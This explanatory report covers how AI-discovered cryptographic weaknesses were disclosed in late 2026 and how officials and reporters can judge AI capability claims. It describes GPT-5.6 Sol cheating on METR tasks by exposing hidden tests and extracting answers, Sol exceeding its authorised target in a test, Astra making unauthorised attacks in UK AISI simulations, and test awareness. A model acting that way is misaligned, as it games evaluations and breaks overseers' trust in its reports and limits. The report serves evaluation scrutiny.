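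On Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 cryptographers had formed the group to review cryptographic breaks and advise on how to disclose them, but they had not yet published a review. Weis then said that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) found it ironic that launching a group to provide measured guidance had fuelled speculation.

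The same day, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he knew of Anthropic's paper from a briefing, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and Hoskinson could later have used it to prove he had known the title. But he had not mixed in any random characters, so anyone could guess titles, hash them and compare the codes. By 7:10 the next morning, someone had found the title.

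Anthropic published four papers at about 6 pm on 30 November, with a statement that the papers had no practical consequences for today's security systems. CIRG published its review the same evening. The most important paper describes an algorithm for attacking structured lattices with a quantum computer. The algorithm's advantage appears only as the ring degree, a quantity in these lattices, increases. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix the ring degree at 256 and gain extra security in other ways, as Eurasia Review's *When AI Accelerates Mathematics, Can Global Digital Trust Keep Up?* explains.

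At the sizes in use, the new attack is far slower than older ones, which are themselves impractical. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM researcher and CIRG member, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG expected other researchers to improve the attack but still recommended moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break older cryptography with far fewer resources.

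Some critics thought Anthropic had caused a panic by keeping a harmless result secret for two weeks. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a draft, asked why "random folks like me" had to reassure cryptocurrency owners. But the reviewers needed time to check the result. Earlier in 2026, Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. A false claim about a standard that the whole world is adopting could have done more damage than the rumours.

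### The two official statements of 2 December

Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA published one statement alone and another with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In both, officials said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA called the threat "significant", while the three agencies jointly said it was not "immediate and widespread". The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two descriptions and that none of the agencies answered its questions.

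The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the agency did not say anyone had broken these methods, and that none of them is currently approved for those networks. The NSA suggested RSA with a longer key as a stopgap, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected RSA to fail soon.

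Private companies hinted at more. That evening eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that "it's a big deal". He told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Cloudflare brought its own deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. On 3 December Google and Mozilla said they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

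Each organisation hinted at which method is weak through its advice or its own plans. These hints are not proof, but an attacker could combine them as easily as a journalist could.

### The market reaction

Bitcoin fell from above $59,000 on the afternoon of Wednesday 2 December to $48,260 by Friday afternoon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026). techAU's *Bitcoin tanks to $42,000 after US encryption warnings spook crypto markets* gives a low of $42,781 on Saturday morning, 27% below Wednesday's price.

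Investors had reason to worry, because bitcoin uses elliptic curves to authorise payments and nobody can reverse a theft. But the fall does not measure how serious the weaknesses are. Bitcoin had already dropped from about $97,000 earlier in the year. In 24 hours, trading platforms also automatically closed more than $2 billion of cryptocurrency positions, mostly bets on rising prices, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Price Crashes 12% To Two-Year Low*.

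On Friday Martin Shkreli, a former hedge fund manager, claimed that OpenAI had proved "P = BQP". This would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including the ones behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. OpenAI denied it. The claim was easier to believe because officials had confirmed a secret discovery but had said almost nothing about it.

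### What the companies confirmed on 5 December

On Saturday, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They confirmed that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Axios saw the statement as an attempt to calm fears and coordinate the message, according to ČT24's Czech report *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*.

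| | Anthropic's lattice papers | The undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, with unreleased models |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at sizes nobody uses | Some of the cryptography now protecting the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| What the government received | Drafts before publication | A report of the weaknesses, followed by close consultation on what to disclose |
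| What the public received | The main papers and proofs | Confirmation that weaknesses exist, and advice to migrate |
| What the companies withheld | Nothing that outsiders need to check the main result | The affected systems, the methods, the cost of an attack and the dates of discovery |
| Who has checked them | CIRG and anyone else who reads the proofs | No outside reviewer has published an assessment |

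The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. It is also unclear whether both companies found the same weaknesses. The most concrete evidence that they take the problem seriously is their costly decision to migrate their own systems by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on common cryptography.

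### Which wording misled

| Source | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 November | The results have no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" | Whether the company had other results that did |
| NSA, 2 December | "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" | How much of the threat comes from AI discoveries and how much from quantum computers |
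| Three agencies, 2 December | "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" | Whether the threat is immediate for a few targets, or widespread but later |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 December | "aren't an immediate threat to the public" | Whether governments or other special targets are in danger |

The three agencies used a misleading phrase. They ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, but many readers thought they had ruled out any immediate threat and any widespread one. For example, IBTimes UK's *Yes, It's a Big Deal* reported that the danger was "neither immediate nor widespread". The agencies should have used that wording if it was what they meant.

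The NSA should have attached a time frame to the word "significant." Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two official statements addressed different questions. Perhaps nobody can decrypt most traffic today, but a secret that must last 20 years is already at risk if an adversary has copied it in encrypted form. This plausibly reconciles the statements, and the agencies could have explained it in two sentences.

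Anthropic's statement of 30 November was accurate about the papers. But many people had been asking whether AI had broken the encryption they used, and they could easily have taken the statement as a general answer. Anthropic probably knew about its other findings by then, since the government announced them less than two days later. It could have written that its reassurance covered only these four papers, though that might have started more speculation.

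### A better sequence

The lattice papers and the undisclosed findings needed different handling. On 16 November, Anthropic could have prepared a short statement about the papers in case the news leaked. The statement would have given the subject, the publication date and the reviewers' view that current systems were safe. CIRG could have launched months earlier, or published its website and first review together.

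For the undisclosed findings, the government and the companies could have done the following:

1. Privately brief allied governments and the companies that maintain browsers, servers and payment systems.
2. Agree on one description of the threat, and have everyone who knows about it use the same words.
3. Publish a single statement saying that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers, which data needs protection first, and when the next update will come.

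The companies waited until 5 December to confirm that the two matters were separate, although Prince had already said so. Officials could have said this on 2 December with little risk to security. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* recommends short, dated updates that separate what is known, what is confidential and what people should do. In its example from 2025, the European Space Agency openly revised an asteroid's chance of impact from 2.8% to 0.001% within a week. However, astronomers could safely publish all their measurements because nobody could use them to steer the asteroid.

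Clearer statements would have prevented only the part of the fall in bitcoin's price that came from confusion. If bitcoin's cryptography is weaker than investors thought, a lower price is reasonable.

### Who outside the United States was told

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that there had been a new and "valid" discovery affecting algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He gave no details. The NCSC's written statement that day refers only to the American advisory, so it is unclear whether British officials had seen the findings or when they first heard of them.

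There is no public sign that any other foreign government knew before 2 December. The cyber agencies of all five Five Eyes countries had jointly warned about frontier AI in June, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), but only American agencies signed the December statements. The EU's rules probably did not yet require a model report, because the companies had not released the models.

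Telling more governments increases the risk of a leak, and some governments would rather exploit a weakness than repair it. The concern about exploitation also applies to the United States, since the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. There is no evidence that the NSA has used these findings, but a foreign government that learned of them late has reason to ask whether it did. Late notice also makes it harder to coordinate upgrades. Days before the American statements, the Bank of England had warned that incompatible national plans for changing cryptography could disrupt international finance.

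### Withholding or publishing

The companies have a strong case for keeping the method secret for now. Publishing it would give every attacker the method years before most organisations could replace the affected cryptography, and nobody could take it back. Even naming the affected system would help attackers, because anyone with a capable model would know where to direct their computing power.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Defenders who do not know which method is weak cannot decide which systems to fix first, and independent cryptographers cannot check the claim for errors. An attacker could also steal the findings from the developer while most defenders remained unaware of the weakness.

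The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her to defend testing their models on cryptography. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument. It is a good reason to look for weaknesses but a weaker reason to publish them immediately, because even a temporary lead gives defenders time. If adversaries will eventually find the same weaknesses, though, secrecy should last only as long as it helps defenders.

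A simple example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose organisations need 24 months to replace a weak method if they know only that some older cryptography is unsafe, and 18 months if they know exactly what to replace. Once the details are public, attackers need 3 months to build a working attack, so systems are exposed for 15 months. If the details stay secret, everything depends on how likely an adversary is to find the weakness independently:

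| Adversary's chance of finding it each month | Average exposure if secret | Exposure if published |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 5 months | 15 months |
| 9% | About 15 months | 15 months |
| 15% | About 18 months | 15 months |

Nobody knows the real figures, and the chance probably rises as other developers' models catch up. An OpenAI model matched Mythos on one simulated attack within weeks. This is a reason to withhold the method for months while the most important systems migrate, and to review the decision often.

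Developers could meanwhile publish more about attacks that failed. Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, urged this before the scare, arguing that uncertainty about what AI had tried could push people to abandon sound cryptography. CIRG later asked developers to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each, which would help defenders choose replacements. However, a list that covered every common method except one would reveal the weak one, so developers may have to limit such reports to the new standards until the migration is further along.

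OpenAI and Anthropic have not said when they will publish the rest. They could set a date now, with an option to delay it if an outside reviewer agrees, and post a hash of their full findings. Unlike Hoskinson, they would need to add enough random characters before hashing to make guessing the text impractical. Once they published the findings, anyone could use the hash to confirm that the companies had not changed them.

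## How to judge a disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders almost nothing to examine when they confirmed their cryptographic findings. But most capability claims come with at least a score or a description of a test, and an official or reporter can learn a lot from these without technical training. Asking questions in a fixed order helps, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless. For example, the number of trials hardly matters if the company tested a different model from the one it is selling.

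### Seven questions

1. Which version of the model did the testers use? Ask for the checkpoint, the date, and whether the safeguards were on. Ask about the version of the test too. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.
2. What tools, budget and elicitation did the model have? Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives Sol's score on a test of command-line work as 88.8, against 88.0 for GPT-5.5. Sol scored 91.9 when it could hand work to other agents, so the setting added more than the new model did.
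3. How did people, or an earlier model, do on the same test under the same conditions? Ask who the people were and how well they knew the work.
4. How many trials did the testers run, and how uncertain is the result? Ask about abandoned runs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6 Astra solved every run "it finished" of a simulated break-in, which leaves open how many it did not finish.
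5. Who ran the test, who paid, and who could change the text? METR (2026) answered this openly for Claude Opus 5.5. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks, took no payment, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before signing off on the final text.
6. What did they leave out? METR warned readers of its November report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic that the published version lacked some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out.
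7. What result would have proved the claim false? "A step change in capability" rules out almost nothing. "It will finish this attack in at least half of 20 attempts" could fail.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or 270 hours

In June 2026 METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release to selected partners. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model should complete in half of its attempts. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do rather than its speed, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

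METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model normally attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h were 12 hours and b were 1, the model would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks.

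Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. On one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Likely error |
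|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Too low, if Sol could have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Too high, because finding the answer is not the same as doing the work |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Too high, if Sol cheated mostly on tasks it could not solve |

Leaving out the cheating attempts is neutral only if Sol cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. It may not have, since OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved. Excluding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

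METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from the scoring rule. Two of them are also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls measurements with this set of tasks unreliable. Even the 11.3-hour figure is based on little evidence, because only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the other 26.

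The seven questions give these answers for the 11.3-hour figure:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Version | METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably without safeguards, but did not specify which one produced the estimate |
| Tools, budget and elicitation | A simple agent harness called ReAct; METR also had OpenAI's guide to setting up its own harness, Codex; no budget given |
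| Baseline | Professionals with about five years' experience who were new to the project |
| Trials and uncertainty | Normally six runs per task; 5 to 40 hours |
| Who ran it and who paid | METR, under a non-disclosure agreement; OpenAI had to approve the post |
| What METR left out | How often Sol cheated, and the other test scores that OpenAI had shared |
| What would prove it false | Honest solutions to many tasks far longer than 40 hours, which this suite could not have tested reliably |

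*How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that METR is funded mainly by philanthropies and accepts free computing credits, but no payment, from AI companies. OpenAI's control over METR's post on the evaluation is a larger concern, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and said it changed no conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review. METR also told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

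METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores from OpenAI that readers could not see. The conclusion may well be right, but it deserves less confidence than one drawn from METR's own measurements.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* placed Sol's 11.3-hour estimate level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That order is right for the central estimates, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the measurements cannot show whether Sol or Opus 4.6 is better. A reporter with room for only one sentence should write that METR could not reliably measure Sol because it cheated too often. Anyone who quotes 11.3 hours should also give the other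 two figures.

People also read too much into the time horizons that METR endorses. An 11-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do 11 hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects to the tasks' lack of realism and to METR's small, unrepresentative sample of human testers. METR has supplied some evidence for the first objection. It found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed an automatic test.

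Multiplying the length of a task by the same amount does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

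*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful, although the best designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. An official who wants to know whether AI can run a research programme should give more weight to results like these than to a longer time horizon on coding tasks.

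### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Each score came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness shows the model the current state of the game, stores what the model can remember, and carries out its moves.

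ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It let Astra carry forward only the notes the model selected, and Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness.

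OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July why memory matters. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

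The two headline scores for Astra also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for about $26,000 | 98.6% for about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for about $41,000 | 99.9% for about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for about $38,000 | 98.0% for about $21,000 |
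| None | 35.2% for about $50,000 | 96.7% for about $23,000 |

Astra scored 36 points higher in OpenAI's adapter than in the Standard harness at "max" effort, and 45 points higher at "high". It even scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. ARC Prize published one score for each setting and no confidence intervals. In the Standard harness, "none" beat "low" by almost 18 points, which suggests that something besides effort affects the scores, so readers shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 98.6% and 99.9%.

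OpenAI's launch announcement said that Astra had saturated the test with a score of 99.9%, without naming the harness in that sentence. Many people then compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

| Sentence | What supports it |
|---|---|
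| "Under the same minimal conditions, Astra did far better than Sol." | 62.7% against 7.8% |
| "With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored almost perfectly on these games." | 99.9% |
| "Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people did." | The Provider Adapter run at max effort, in which Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels |
| "Scores rose from 7.8% to 99.9% in one generation." | Nothing, because the harness changed too |
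| "Astra can do anything a person can." | Nothing; ARC Prize itself does not claim this |

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of moves among those who completed each level, so the baseline excludes people who gave up. Although humans can solve every game, a typical person scores below 100% because the score also rewards using few moves. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

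ARC Prize ran both tests on games it does not fully publish, which makes the scores more credible than ones a developer produces on public games. It published what every run cost but not who paid. A poor score with OpenAI's memory features would have disproved the claim that Astra can master these games. No score could show whether Astra copes as well with real work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

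Readers can practice the procedure on a claim from Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents. The company reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in the company's own harness, against an official score of 30.16%. Before repeating this, a reporter should ask whether the company used the public games, whether it adjusted the harness while watching the results, and whether ARC Prize has repeated the test. If the result holds up, a near-perfect score with a custom harness no longer distinguishes Astra from an older rival. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels results by harness.

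### When the claim is that a model cannot do something

A developer may report that its model failed every attempt at a dangerous task. How much this proves depends on the number of attempts. If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰.

To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with ten failures, set this chance to 5%:

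(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.741

p ≈ 0.259

After ten straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 26%. If the rate were any higher, a run like this would happen less than 5% of the time. This bound is one-sided, which suits a reader who only worries that the rate is too high. The usual two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end and would give an upper bound of 31%.

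For n attempts the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large:

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Low success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. But an attacker who could run it 50 times, and could tell when it had worked, would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

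The bound also holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble the task the reader cares about. Ten runs of a single task are weak evidence about other tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Running each of five tasks twice could therefore provide little more evidence than five independent attempts, for which the bound is 45%.

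OpenAI made a claim of this kind when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Prompted by the Hugging Face attack, it had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in "0% of cases". The comparison suggests a real improvement, but to rely on the 0%, a reader needs to know how many runs it came from and whether Astra's safeguards were also off. thezvi describes Astra as highly aware of being in a test, sometimes without showing it. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, more runs will not correct for that. UK AISI later reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations, so the 0% does not carry over to every test.

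The phrase "no significant uplift" is ambiguous. Uplift is the extra help a model gives people compared with the tools they already have, and testers measure it by giving the model to one group and not to another. The phrase can mean that the difference between the groups was too small to matter, or only that it could have been due to chance. A small trial can easily miss a difference that matters.

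A developer can truthfully report no significant uplift from a small trial even if its model helps people substantially. Suppose ten people use the model, ten others work without it, and nobody in the second group succeeds. If two people succeed with the model, the probability that both would be in that group by chance is (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or 24%. For three successes it is 11%, and for four it is 4%, so the trial needs at least four successes to reach significance at the usual 5% level. If the model raised the true success rate from 0 to 30%, about 65% of such trials would still have fewer than four successes. The developer should state before the trial how much uplift would be worrying, and afterwards report the largest uplift consistent with the data.

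Even a well-supported claim that a model lacks a capability applies only to the model and conditions tested. Sol failed every attempt at the simulated break-in that Engadget described, but within months GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Based on those attempts, Astra's true success rate is probably at least 78%.

### Questions to ask in a briefing

METR used a list of questions to supplement its testing of GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to this "assurance checklist" increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. An official can do something similar in an hour:

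- Is this the version that you will release or that your staff already use? What has changed since the test?
- Were the safeguards on? What happened with them off?
- What harness, tools and computing budget did the model have, and was it still improving when the budget ran out?
- How did your previous model and a skilled person do under the same conditions?
- How many attempts did you make, on how many different tasks, and how many did you exclude or abandon?
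- Did the model cheat or show that it recognised the test? How did you score those runs?
- Who outside the company has repeated this, who paid them, and could you have stopped them from publishing?
- Which other tests of this ability did you run, and what was the least reassuring result?
- What result would have changed your mind, and did you write it down before the test?

A reporter can ask the same questions and should also ask the company to approve one sentence that states the result with its conditions. If a spokesperson rejects "99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features", they have to explain what is wrong with it.

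A company's refusal to answer a question does not prove that the answer is bad. Its representative may not know, a contract may prevent disclosure, or the details may help an attacker. The company may also refuse to describe its test questions because they could end up in the training data for future models. The contents of a test on pathogens should stay secret, but disclosing the number of attempts and the date of the checkpoint would rarely help a rival or a criminal.

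How much an official can infer from a company's refusal to give its worst result depends on how often companies also refuse for models without a dangerous ability. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability, and companies refuse for 60% of dangerous models and 30% of the others. A refusal then raises the chance of danger from 20% to 33%, which justifies further questions but not an accusation. If every company refuses as a matter of policy, an official learns nothing about the model from the refusal. It also helps to know whether the company ran the test at all, so an official should ask that separately.

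If a company says its model failed every time but will not give the number of attempts, the listener cannot calculate an upper bound on the model's success rate and should not repeat the claim as a finding. An official can ask whether government testers or an outside evaluator may see the number in confidence.
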